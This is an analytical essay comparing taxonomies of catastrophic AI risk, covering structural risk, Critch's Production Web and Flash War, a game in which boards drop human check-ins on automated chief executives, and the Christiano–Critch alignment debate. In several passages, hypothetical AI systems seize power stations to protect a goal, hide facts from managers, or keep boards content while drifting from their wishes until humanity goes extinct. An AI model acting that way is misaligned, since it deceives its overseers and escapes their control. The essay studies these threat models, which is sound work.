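An AI system far more capable than any human might take control of power stations and communications to protect a goal that nobody meant it to have. The catastrophe is "bigger than expected" if the system's makers thought it was a minor research prototype, "worse than expected" if they thought it would transform the economy safely, and willful indifference if they saw the danger and went ahead. The system, its goal and the number of people it kills could be identical in all three cases.

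To prevent a repeat, an engineer would need to know how the system acquired its goal. The DeepMind group's distinction between specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation was meant to help with that, but the tree classifies the case the same way whatever the answer. Critch and Russell discuss alignment methods mainly under "worse than expected", although the makers of the supposed prototype would have needed the same methods.

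A legislator might find the three headings more helpful than a description of the system's goal. If the makers did not realise that their prototype could affect the world, the law could require tests before anyone runs such a system. If they considered the risk but misjudged it, independent experts might have caught the error. If they knew the risk and went ahead, more research inside the company would probably not have stopped them.

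Critch and Russell could reply that they never meant to classify goals, and that the analyst can study goals after choosing a type. This is a good defence of the tree as a guide to responsibility. It is less convincing if a funder or government uses the tree to decide which problems need attention, because misaligned AI would appear as a small part of several headings without having its own.

### Creators, deployers and users

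All five questions are about creators, but people who only use a technology can do as much harm with it. The first question asks about accountability for creating the technology, yet Critch and Russell's description of type 1 refers to its "creation or use". In "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", one of their type 1 stories, the scientists who developed the algorithm look like a unified group. An analyst who takes the first question literally would therefore answer "yes" and probably place the story under "bigger than expected", since the scientists presumably did not foresee what employers and police would do. Critch and Russell come close to saying this when they remark, in their discussion of type 2, that in both type 1 stories a technology's reach grows as people copy or modify it.

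Weaponization raises the same difficulty. The makers of a delivery drone do not intend harm, so an analyst who asks about them will never reach criminal weaponization, even after somebody has loaded the drone with explosives. The type fits only if the person who modified the drone counts as the creator of a new technology. But Critch and Russell list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under "bigger than expected", where the original makers are still the creators. They do not explain how much someone must change a product to become its creator. This problem would be common with AI models that anyone can download and retrain.

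Their remedy for criminal weaponization is also addressed to the original developer. They imagine a tool that describes pictures in words but refuses to describe pictures of people, so that nobody can use it to track individuals. A hacker might remove the code that makes it refuse. To prevent this, the developer could use program obfuscation, which scrambles the program so that it gives the same answers as before but nobody can take it apart. In 2023 the versions with the best theoretical support were still too inefficient for practical use. Obfuscation would be a sensible precaution, but the developer who takes it intends no harm and would never be classified under type 5.

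An analyst could repair the tree by asking its questions separately about each party. In the blackout, the developer did not foresee what would happen when four utilities used its product, so its part would count as "bigger than expected". A utility whose managers understood the danger but preferred the savings would count as willfully indifferent. The regulator would still have no type because it neither made nor used the system, even though a daily check by the regulator was the easiest remedy. This version is more informative, but it puts one catastrophe under several headings, which a decision tree is supposed to avoid.

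The word "primarily" in the first question causes a further problem. In the incident where an AI agent obeyed someone who was not its owner, four parties might be at fault. To use the tree, an analyst must first decide whether any of them was primarily accountable, which people would argue about after a disaster. The tree works best after that argument is settled, or in planning, where the analyst can set the facts of a hypothetical scenario.

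### Recording who and why separately

Later schemes avoid having to choose which question comes first by recording each answer separately. Slattery and colleagues developed the causal half of their repository from Yampolskiy's matrix, which they chose because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. Their coders found "cause" too broad, since it seemed to include intent and timing, so the team replaced it with "actor", and later with "entity" after an expert pointed out that people use guns to kill but guns are not actors.

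The finished scheme also lets coders answer "other" for the entity and for the intent. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as one that comes from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Taken literally, this definition groups a terrorist attack with pollution that a company foresees and accepts, though Critch and Russell separate the two with their fourth question. The developer that warns of catastrophe and builds anyway might also count as acting intentionally under this definition.

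Slattery and colleagues had enough information to code 1,480 of their 1,725 risks in this way. They attributed 42% to AI, 38% to humans and 20% to "other". When they combined entity with intent, different subjects produced very different patterns:

| Subject of the risk | Human, intentional | Human, unintentional | AI, intentional | AI, unintentional | Other combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
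| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 68% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 75% | 0% | 7% | 1% | 15% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 77% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 1% | 4% | 51% | 6% | 38% |
| Competitive dynamics | 38% | 14% | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Multi-agent risks | 2% | 4% | 23% | 32% | 40% |

Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding. The last column combines all cases the coders marked "other" for entity, intent or both. The percentages are shares of the descriptions researchers have written, so they do not measure how often such harms happen or how likely they are.

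The first three rows cluster under intentional human action, as expected, because they are forms of malicious use and malice implies intent. Descriptions of AI pursuing its own goals also have one dominant combination, which is intentional action by the AI system.

Multi-agent risks are spread much more widely. No combination has more than 32% of the descriptions, and 17% have "other" for both entity and intent. The descriptions vary mainly in intent. Slattery and colleagues attributed 66% of them to AI and only 6% to humans, although they define multi-agent risks by the agents' incentives and the structure of the system they form. People usually choose that structure, for example by selling one product to four competing buyers. If the coding is right, most researchers who write about groups of AI systems give these people little attention.

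This evidence is thin, however. Multi-agent risks appear in only 7% of the 74 documents, so the whole row comes from a few authors. One person coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. The coders followed each author's wording and tried not to guess at intentions. The row is therefore better evidence of how these authors describe risks than of who causes the harm.

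The scheme can code diffusion of responsibility only as "other", which covers both harms that arise from people and AI together and harms where the author didn't say who caused them. An analyst who looked up all the risks coded "other" would find complicated interactions mixed with vague sentences. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between humans and AI simplifies harms that depend on both.

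They also coded the risks in Critch and Russell's paper, but listed none of them under "other" for entity or in the multi-agent category. If they coded diffusion of responsibility at all, they must therefore have listed its entity as either humans or AI. Critch and Russell put this type first because no single group is accountable for it, but the other classification does not seem to record that.

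*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin, has a separate place for the number of actors. Chin scores six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions. Three of the dimensions concern who acts and why:

| Risk | Intent | Entity | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Intentional | Humans | Single |
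| Cyber offence | Intentional | Variable | Single |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | AI | Single |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Variable | Multiple |
| Environmental risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable |
| Geopolitical risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable |

The last column comes closest to Critch and Russell's first question. Chin describes multi-agent risks as harms from interactions whose cause nobody can trace to a single agent. Of the six, only gradual loss of control clearly qualifies. For such risks, he recommends mapping how the agents interact and building shared infrastructure for them. For intentional harm, he recommends customer identity checks and stronger security, and for unintentional harm, better accountability and investigating what caused incidents.

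Sudden loss of control also has a clear place in this classification, unlike in the decision tree. The AI system is listed as the entity, whatever its makers expected. Chin marks the intent as variable because the system does not have to intend harm, as long as it is competent enough to carry out a plan that ends in catastrophe. An analyst can also combine answers that the tree keeps separate, for example by recording that many companies contributed to a harm and some of them foresaw it.

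The drawback is that the results are less definite. Seven of the 18 scores in the table are "variable", including two of the three for geopolitical risk. Chin describes that risk as the result of countries racing to develop AI ahead of their rivals, so one might expect it to involve more than one actor. He acknowledges that his choice of dimensions is subjective. The scores are also not always consistent. His summary lists gradual loss of control as a risk from competent systems, but his discussion lists competence as variable for that risk.

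One problem is that each row covers a broad class of events. A cyberattack may be the work of a person, an AI system or both, so no single "entity" score could be right for all cyberattacks. Individual scenarios are easier to score. The blackout would count as multi-agent in all three versions, because one utility buying late would not have caused a regional shortage. Its score for intent would depend on what the managers knew and what the system had hidden from them.

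## What is a harmful process that no particular agent drives?

Replacing the managers of all four utilities in the blackout example might have changed very little, because the new managers would have faced the same pressure to buy late. Researchers call this structural risk, meaning risk that comes from the incentives and relations among actors rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault.

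### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 analysts commonly divided the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses a system unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division focuses on the last step before the harm. An analyst who blames a careless engineer will recommend better engineering, and one who blames a malicious user will recommend restrictions or punishment. Both assume that the harm would have been much less likely if one party had behaved differently.

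Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations the danger would stay about the same. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all, and according to a prominent interpretation, this helped cause a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

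They described an influence that runs in two directions. First, AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. A country with nuclear weapons deters attack by being able to strike back afterwards. If AI helps a rival find that country's hidden missiles and submarines, the country's leaders have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if they only want to defend themselves. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons. Similarly, if AI helps hackers more than it helps defenders, states will feel pressure to break into one another's networks before a crisis begins.

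The situation can also change how people build and use AI. One example is the 2018 crash of a self-driving Uber. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. On this account, Turchin and Denkenberger's remedy, better recognition of pedestrians, would not have prevented the crash by itself, because the engineers would still have had a reason to disable the brake.

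A legislature can reduce such pressure within one country through safety rules and liability laws that apply to every company, but no legislature has authority over countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. A government can feel unable to do without a weapon even when it knows the weapon is prone to accidents.

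In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) advised against adding "structural" as a third category alongside accidents and misuse. They regarded structure mainly as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, including those two. The Uber crash involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives, so it is both an accident and a structural problem. When researchers publish a powerful model to improve their reputations and someone else uses it for mass misinformation, both incentives and malice contribute to the harm. It therefore makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking how much a particular risk depends on incentives, or how much it would fall if the incentives changed.

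Clarke later thought that even this added unnecessary abstraction. In a comment under the post, Clarke reduced the idea to a reminder that when something goes wrong, the cause may be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a mixture of all three. Labelling a case by the cause "mostly" responsible did not seem worthwhile to Clarke, because it was unclear what "mostly" meant.

Clarke was replying to a reader who objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, because the engineers must have realised that their decision would probably make the cars less safe. Another comment listed the grades of fault that lawyers distinguish, from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Those grades depend on what a person knew or should have known. An engineer who disables a brake is equally reckless whether or not refusing would have ended their career,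 so the grades leave out the pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to notice.

Clarke's short version is the most practical of these proposals because an analyst can apply it to a case without first choosing a category. Its weakness is that almost every decision has some incentive behind it. Incentives explain a harm only if other people in the same position would probably have done the same thing.

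### Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) built his concept of the robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) around this kind of substitution of one agent for another. "Multipolar" describes a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of one.

Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep walking and the distracted person hurries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the route, and that may be different people at different times. Critch added that persuading the whole group to go elsewhere is sometimes easier than keeping one person away from the restaurant. He thought the same might be true of some paths to human extinction. Aligning or shutting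 down one AI system or company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who helped with the concept, called a process "agent-agnostic" when the relationship between roles, such as producer and consumer, explains the major decisions better than the character of any particular firm does. An investigator would therefore ask whether the market has monopolies, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, and whether unions exist. Gilbert thought the most likely path to this kind of catastrophe was a form of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

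Critch thought that a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that brings the process back when it goes off course. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating whenever the room gets too cold. On the walk to the restaurant, people who fall behind hurry to catch up. In a competitive market, slow producers lose business to faster ones. Someone who has identified the loop can predict the general direction of events without knowing who will do what.

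Such loops can also protect people. Critch supported a proposal for private regulators to compete at reducing AI risks, because competition might help regulation keep up with technology. He also recommended learning from organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, since their routines keep working when the staff change.

### The Production Web and the Flash War

Critch's main example is the Production Web. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies use it to build software that advises managers. Managers soon find that the software can run their departments without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry.

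The most automated companies in construction, materials, real estate and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to bring an antitrust case against the companies, because the case would have to show that consumers are worse off. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content.

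Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing objectives incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer live.

Critch told the story three times and changed who did what:

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
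| Work that companies automate first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| How companies handle money | They abandon slow human banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep their customers |
| What governments do | They lose track of the companies because they have no ordinary payments to audit | As in 1a | They demand detailed reports, then relax their rules when laxer countries grow faster |
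| Ending | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

In each version, companies that automate more gain an advantage over those that automate less, and people lose control. Changing one step does not stop the process. For example, companies stop using banks that stay slow, but if the banks automate to keep up, people lose control of banking too. Critch also wrote a much faster version, with the same ending, in which software organisations trade in a new digital currency.

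The repeated ending explains what Critch meant by agent-agnostic, but it isn't evidence about real economies, since he wrote all the versions himself. One reader, who called the post one of the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios, still doubted an assumption behind nearly all the stories, that a large part of the economy would always make the most efficient change available. In practice, a large company can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. The reader thought more detailed scenarios could address this. Until someone writes them, the assumed strength of the control loop remains the weakest part of Critch's case.

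Another reader thought the biggest problems do concern agency and that the post distracted people from them. He considered this view close to Paul Christiano's.

Critch's Flash War is an example that doesn't depend on efficient markets. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the monitoring systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people watch the screens and have public orders to retaliate if they see an attack. One day a system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. Leaving the final step to people doesn't help, because their orders leave them almost nothing to decide.

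An analyst could call the Flash War an accident, and more reliable detectors would make it less likely. Critch agreed but pointed out that the malfunction would have been harmless if the two countries had not been threatening each other with annihilation. Reducing distrust and finding ways to de-escalate would also make the war less likely.

Critch offered two explanations of how humanity would have died out in the Production Web. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents destroyed humanity together, and each played a significant role but none was primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce more caused people to gradually lose control of the world and finally go extinct. Critch and Russell's later category of diffusion of responsibility follows the agent-focused explanation, since it depends on how many parties share accountability.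 An analyst who uses that category still has to find out what kept all those parties moving in the same direction.

Critch considered the two explanations complementary, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. Engineers and companies could try to give every agent a strong preference against harming or marginalising people. Governments and industries could also reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and help companies deal with one another more cooperatively. Critch thought both remedies were valuable and arguably necessary, but he admitted that "tolerable" still needed a definition.

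He chose not to call the process an agent because he thought this would cause more confusion than it was worth. He did suggest that a process could count as an agent if its boundary cuts across the agents that carry it out and if it tends to keep working when somebody interferes with one of them.

His caution seems right. Once we know that slow companies lose business, we learn nothing more by saying that the market wants speed, just as we learn nothing more by saying that a thermostat wants warmth once we know how it works. Calling the market an agent could also mislead people about remedies, since governments can threaten or bargain with a company but not with competitive pressure.

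### Two boards and an automated chief executive

A small game shows how such a process can work. Suppose two rival companies are each run by an automated chief executive. Each board requires check-ins, where people review the chief executive's plans before it acts. Each board gets a payoff of 1 from keeping this control.

The market offers a total profit of 4. If both companies work at the same speed, each earns 2. If only one board drops the check-ins, its company closes deals faster and takes the whole profit. Adding the profit to the value of control gives these results:

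| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps check-ins | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drops check-ins | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its check-ins, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. A therefore does better by dropping them whatever B does, and game theorists say that dropping dominates keeping. B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both boards drop their check-ins and get 2, although each would have had 3 if both had kept them. They have given up control and earn no more profit than before.

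The order of the decisions does not change the outcome. Suppose A decides first and B can see what A has done. B will drop its check-ins whatever A did, because it prefers 4 to 3 and 2 to 1. A can predict this, so it is choosing between 1 and 2, and it drops its check-ins too. The same reasoning applies if B decides first. An investigator could discover which board moved first, but replacing that board with another that had the same priorities would not have prevented the outcome.

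Suppose A's owners appoint a board that will never give up its check-ins. B still gets 4 by dropping its own, and A gets only 1, all of it from control and none from profit. This is an improvement, because one company remains under human supervision. But without profit, A will have trouble paying its staff or raising money, and its owners will be tempted to replace the board. Replacing it would correspond to the distracted walker hurrying to rejoin the group. If the owners keep the board and A fails, the only company left is B, which has no check-ins.

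Critch's "tolerable level" of competitive pressure also has a definite meaning in the game. A board that drops its check-ins loses control worth 1 but moves profit worth 2 in its own favour. If speed moved profit worth less than 1, both boards would do better by keeping their check-ins. A regulator could achieve this by limiting how fast automated companies may close deals with one another. A fine of more than 1 for dropping check-ins would also work. Neither measure requires changing what the boards or the chief executives want.

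Changing what the boards want could also work, but only if it happened at both companies. If each board gave its rival's results more than half as much weight as its own, both would keep their check-ins. If only one board did this, it would end up with 1, like the board that refused to give way. So the game supports Critch's claim that the two kinds of remedy are complementary, but it also shows that a remedy aimed at agents has to reach all of them.

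Real companies usually compete for many years, which can make cooperation easier. Suppose each board promises to keep its check-ins for as long as the other does. A board that breaks the agreement gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. If it cares enough about the future and sees no definite end to the competition, it will keep the agreement. But this works only if each board can see whether the other still holds real check-ins and if a year's lead is not enough to drive a rival out of business, and neither condition holds for long in the Production Web.

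*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, reports that they rated competitive dynamics and governance failure as severe, with a 14–17% chance of catastrophic outcomes if business continues as usual. The study says that under these conditions caution puts AI developers at a competitive disadvantage, as it does the careful board. It adds that developers may be tempted to press for weaker regulation, which would make it harder to introduce a fine for dropping check-ins.

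The experts also pointed to economies of scale in computing power and to feedback between commercial and political power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that safeguards built into individual models cannot resolve such problems. Its percentages are the experts' opinions, and nobody has measured how often competition leads AI companies to give up a safeguard.

### Schemes that sort by process

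Critch described a kind of process but did not turn it into a full classification. Later schemes sort risks by how a catastrophe develops or how agents interact.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) sorts existential risks by how the catastrophe unfolds. A decisive risk is the possibility that a superintelligent AI system abruptly causes human extinction or irreversible decline. An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

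A decisive catastrophe starts with one system, reaches almost every part of society and accelerates in one direction. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many systems, each affecting a few parts of society, and becomes dangerous as their effects combine.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in institutions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments that distrust one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

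Somebody presumably planned the cyberattack, so an analyst who sorts catastrophes by their most immediate cause would call this malicious use. Kasirzadeh classifies it as accumulative because the earlier damage made the attack so destructive.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread quickly, but not that recovery would be impossible, which is the part of the definition that most needs support.

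Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, though she acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which early warning signs to look for. She recommends managing decisive risks through central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends having many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system.

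Critch's stories show gaps in the scheme. The Flash War is sudden but involves no superintelligence. The Production Web is slow but needs no triggering event, and the same is true of some accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them. Grey and Segerie use the terms "decisive" and "accumulative" differently, to divide systemic risks, which allows for a sudden catastrophe that no misaligned system caused. Their accumulative risks include mass unemployment, concentrated power and people's growing dependence on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

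Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether we want them to cooperate. Their scheme has three main categories:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to achieve it together.
- Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives fail to cooperate although they could all benefit.
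- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where we want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

One test of miscoordination used two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, trained on different traffic rules. One learned to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to move left, following an Indian convention. In 40 simulated encounters, the pair failed to clear a path 31 times, while copies without this training failed twice. Each rule works well if everyone follows it, so testing either model alone would not have revealed the problem.

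The distinction helps predict which problems will get worse. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination. But more capable agents may worsen conflict and collusion because they are better at pursuing interests that differ from everyone else's. Aligning each agent with its own principal will not prevent conflict if the principals want different things.

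Their definition of conflict covers any outcome that could be improved for at least one party without making another worse off, provided that the parties' interests partly overlap. The check-in game ends in conflict when both boards drop their check-ins, because each gets 2 when both could get 3. If only A's board keeps its check-ins, the result doesn't count as conflict, because any improvement for A would leave B worse off. But A is worse off than when both boards dropped them, and B's chief executive still works unsupervised. The definition can therefore miss an outcome that is unfair or dangerous but not wasteful.

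Some failures do not depend on objectives, so Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors separately, including selection pressures, unstable feedback between agents and the way errors spread through a network. They attribute the 2010 flash crash to feedback and network effects, and do not classify it as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. The blackout fits their scheme quite well. It was a conflict because all four utilities would have been better off buying more power early. They failed together because they used identical software.

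Their scheme focuses on interactions among AI agents and leaves out anything that could happen in much the same way with a single AI system. This makes it narrower than Critch's concept, in which people and machines can take over each other's roles. For example, the board members who drop their check-ins could all be human.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, study behaviour that appears only when many agents interact. Working at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, they identified 17 risks and grouped them into seven categories:

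| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Communication | Agents exchange too little information, or communicate in ways people cannot follow |
| Start-up | An early mistake spreads and shapes later decisions |
| Limit | Agents gradually settle into the same harmful behaviour |
| Exit | Agents that distrust the system leave it, and it stops working |
| Coalition-building | Agents tacitly agree to keep prices high |
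| Resource management | Agents overuse something they share |
| Complexification | Interactions become chaotic |

These categories can overlap because start-up, limit and exit risks depend on when or how a problem develops, while resource risks depend on what the agents share. The blackout could be a limit risk, because all the systems settled into buying late, or a resource risk, because they drew on the same spare capacity. The scheme therefore works better as a checklist than as a way to sort each catastrophe into a single category.

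Darius and colleagues also describe a harmful process that does not depend on competition. In their scenario, AI agents in several government departments assess welfare applicants. One agent wrongly marks an applicant as high-risk, and the others treat the mark as a fact. The applicant and others from similar neighbourhoods face more document requests and home inspections, and some of them stop applying. The system treats the drop in applications as a drop in need, and departments cut their budgets.

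No department set out to give citizens a social score, but the marks have the same effect as one. The scenario is a projection that Darius and colleagues based on documented problems with systems such as SyRI, which Dutch authorities used to look for welfare fraud. They call one of the risks "strategic misalignment", in which each agent adapts rationally to the system and so reinforces it. "Misalignment" has a different meaning here than in alignment research, since every agent may be doing what its principal wants.

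Reducing competitive pressure would not help these applicants. Darius and colleagues distinguish feedback that reinforces a change from feedback that counteracts it, and they expect a system to become unstable when it has only one kind. In the welfare scenario, a rule that high-risk marks expire unless a person confirms them would add useful counteracting feedback. The fine does the same in the check-in game. Because "structural risk" covers both cases, an investigator has to find the loop that sustains the harm in order to choose between such remedies.

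## Would these catastrophes still happen if every AI served its principal?

In one version of the blackout, the utility's managers understood the danger of buying power late but preferred the savings. Their AI system did what they wanted, and sixty people died. Harm to outsiders therefore doesn't require misalignment. Human extinction is harder to explain this way, because it would also kill the managers and shareholders the AI systems were supposed to serve.

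Single/single alignment means that one AI system serves the interests of one principal. If it would prevent the extinctions in Critch's stories, those stories only describe how misaligned systems spread, and an agent-centred classification already covers them. Otherwise, a list of catastrophes needs a separate category for processes.

### Do the companies in Critch's story serve their owners?

The dispute began in 2021 in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the management software in the Production Web fails the people who own and use it, which is misalignment in the ordinary sense. She accepted that aligned systems with different principals might still reach an outcome bad for all of them. But she thought people could ask those systems to design more cooperative successors,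 and that each system would have a reason to become more cooperative if it thought others might do the same.

In the check-in game, for example, a chief executive could promise to keep its check-ins as long as its rival does the same. It would do no worse than by dropping them outright if the rival drops its own, and it would earn 3 instead of 2 if the rival makes the same promise. This works only if each company can verify what the other is doing.

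Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked why a company would try to maximise production if its AI systems were serving its shareholders. Competition may push every company to produce and invest as much as it can, but this does not determine what anyone does with the proceeds. He asked Critch what an aligned AI chief executive would decide as its company gradually stopped benefiting people. It could tell the board what was happening and ask for help. If food or oxygen ran short, it could work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for its factories.

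Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now, because companies usually aim at a high share price. For example, a shareholder who lives beside a company's factory may lose more from the pollution than she gains from her shares.

Critch replied that the boards would have given up their check-ins to keep pace with competitors. A chief executive might warn its board that its decisions would match the board's wishes less closely, and the board would tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they would fail to agree on it. Critch considered these systems highly, though imperfectly, aligned, and he attributed the failure to the bargaining among the boards.

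Christiano thought a system was plainly misaligned if it kept its board content with each decision while moving further from what the board really wanted. He considered this a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He would expect the same behaviour from existing machine-learning systems if companies deployed them in this role without any progress on alignment.

Whether the chief executive is serving its owners depends largely on what it knows, which Critch's story leaves vague. If it foresees their deaths and says nothing, Christiano is right. If it warns them and they order it to continue, it is serving its principal and the order is the problem. Critch describes such a warning when the boards drop their check-ins. If it honestly fails to foresee the danger, it is loyal but incompetent. By the end of the Production Web, however, everyone knows that the companies are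 destroying the conditions for human life and nobody can stop them, so it is hard to say whom the systems are serving.

One participant suggested that Christiano and Critch disagreed about how hard the check-ins would be. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, a system that needed them would be only slightly misaligned. If each one took a large part of the effort of training the system, Christiano's description would fit better. The participant guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become harder as AI became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive market.

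### Is alignment a matter of degree?

Critch thought Christiano was using "aligned" as a yes-or-no label, although alignment research improves systems by degrees. He warned against treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1, since 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴), while 1 raised to the same power is still 1.

This calculation assumes that a system makes a million decisions, each with an independent 99.99% chance of being acceptable, and that one bad decision causes disaster. The system would make 100 bad decisions on average, and whether those would cause disaster depends on what they are. If all the decisions depended on the same hidden flaw, so that they were all acceptable or all bad, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 99.99%. Copies of one AI model probably fall between these two cases.

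The number could also describe a gradual loss, in which a system keeps 99.99% of its alignment at each of a million steps. The calculation then assumes that nothing repairs the damage. If a check after every step restored 1% of whatever was missing, alignment would settle at about 99%. Critch considered whether a nearly aligned system would correct itself, but doubted that this would work over a wide range or regardless of how other parties behaved. His calculation is therefore most relevant when nobody is correcting the system, and in his story the boards give up the meetings at which they could correct it.

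Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought the failures in the story were too large to count as small shortfalls. Critch replied that he expected companies to release a system once it was reliable enough to give its owners a competitive advantage. That standard could be much lower than the one needed for humanity to survive in a world full of such systems. A company could then correctly describe its product as aligned by its customers' standard.

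### How fast does competition erode human values?

Critch feared that organisations with no aim except acquiring more resources would outcompete those that also care about, say, people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought the competitive disadvantage of keeping human values was too small for this to matter. In his example, a person saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the person's share of it has fallen by about half.

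The simplest model gives a smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return and reinvests whatever they save, each person's wealth grows at a rate proportional to their savings rate. When the economy has grown by a factor of 10,000, the person's wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900, so they keep about 69% of their original share. Christiano may have had a different model in mind. If people spend 5% or 1% of their total wealth each time the economy doubles, the person keeps about 58%, which is closer to his figure.

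An economy growing 3% a year takes about 310 years to expand 10,000-fold. Losing a third of one's influence over three centuries is hardly a catastrophe, and taxes could easily reverse the loss. Christiano pointed out that governments already redistribute far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

However, the result depends heavily on how much slower the careful party grows:

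| Careful party's growth rate, as a share of the economy's | Share it keeps after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 96% (Christiano's example) | 69% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano's example treats respecting human values as a small extra expense. Critch worried instead that companies that wait for people to approve each deal might grow much more slowly than those that don't. In the check-in game, the careful board loses all its profit immediately. Neither Christiano nor Critch measured how much human supervision would slow a company down, so the calculation cannot settle their dispute.

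Alignment mattered so much to Christiano because a company that can trust its AI system does not need to supervise every deal, so it can keep its values without slowing down. He thought that making systems trustworthy was probably the main burden of keeping human values. If that burden is large, the lower rows of the table become relevant.

### Would governments step in?

Carl Shulman, who joined the same discussion, argued that a few powerful states could stop the process. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These states regulate companies, and sometimes invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell these states' leaders that unregulated AI was about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves.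 The states would be few enough to reach an agreement and powerful enough to enforce it, even if it required large sacrifices.

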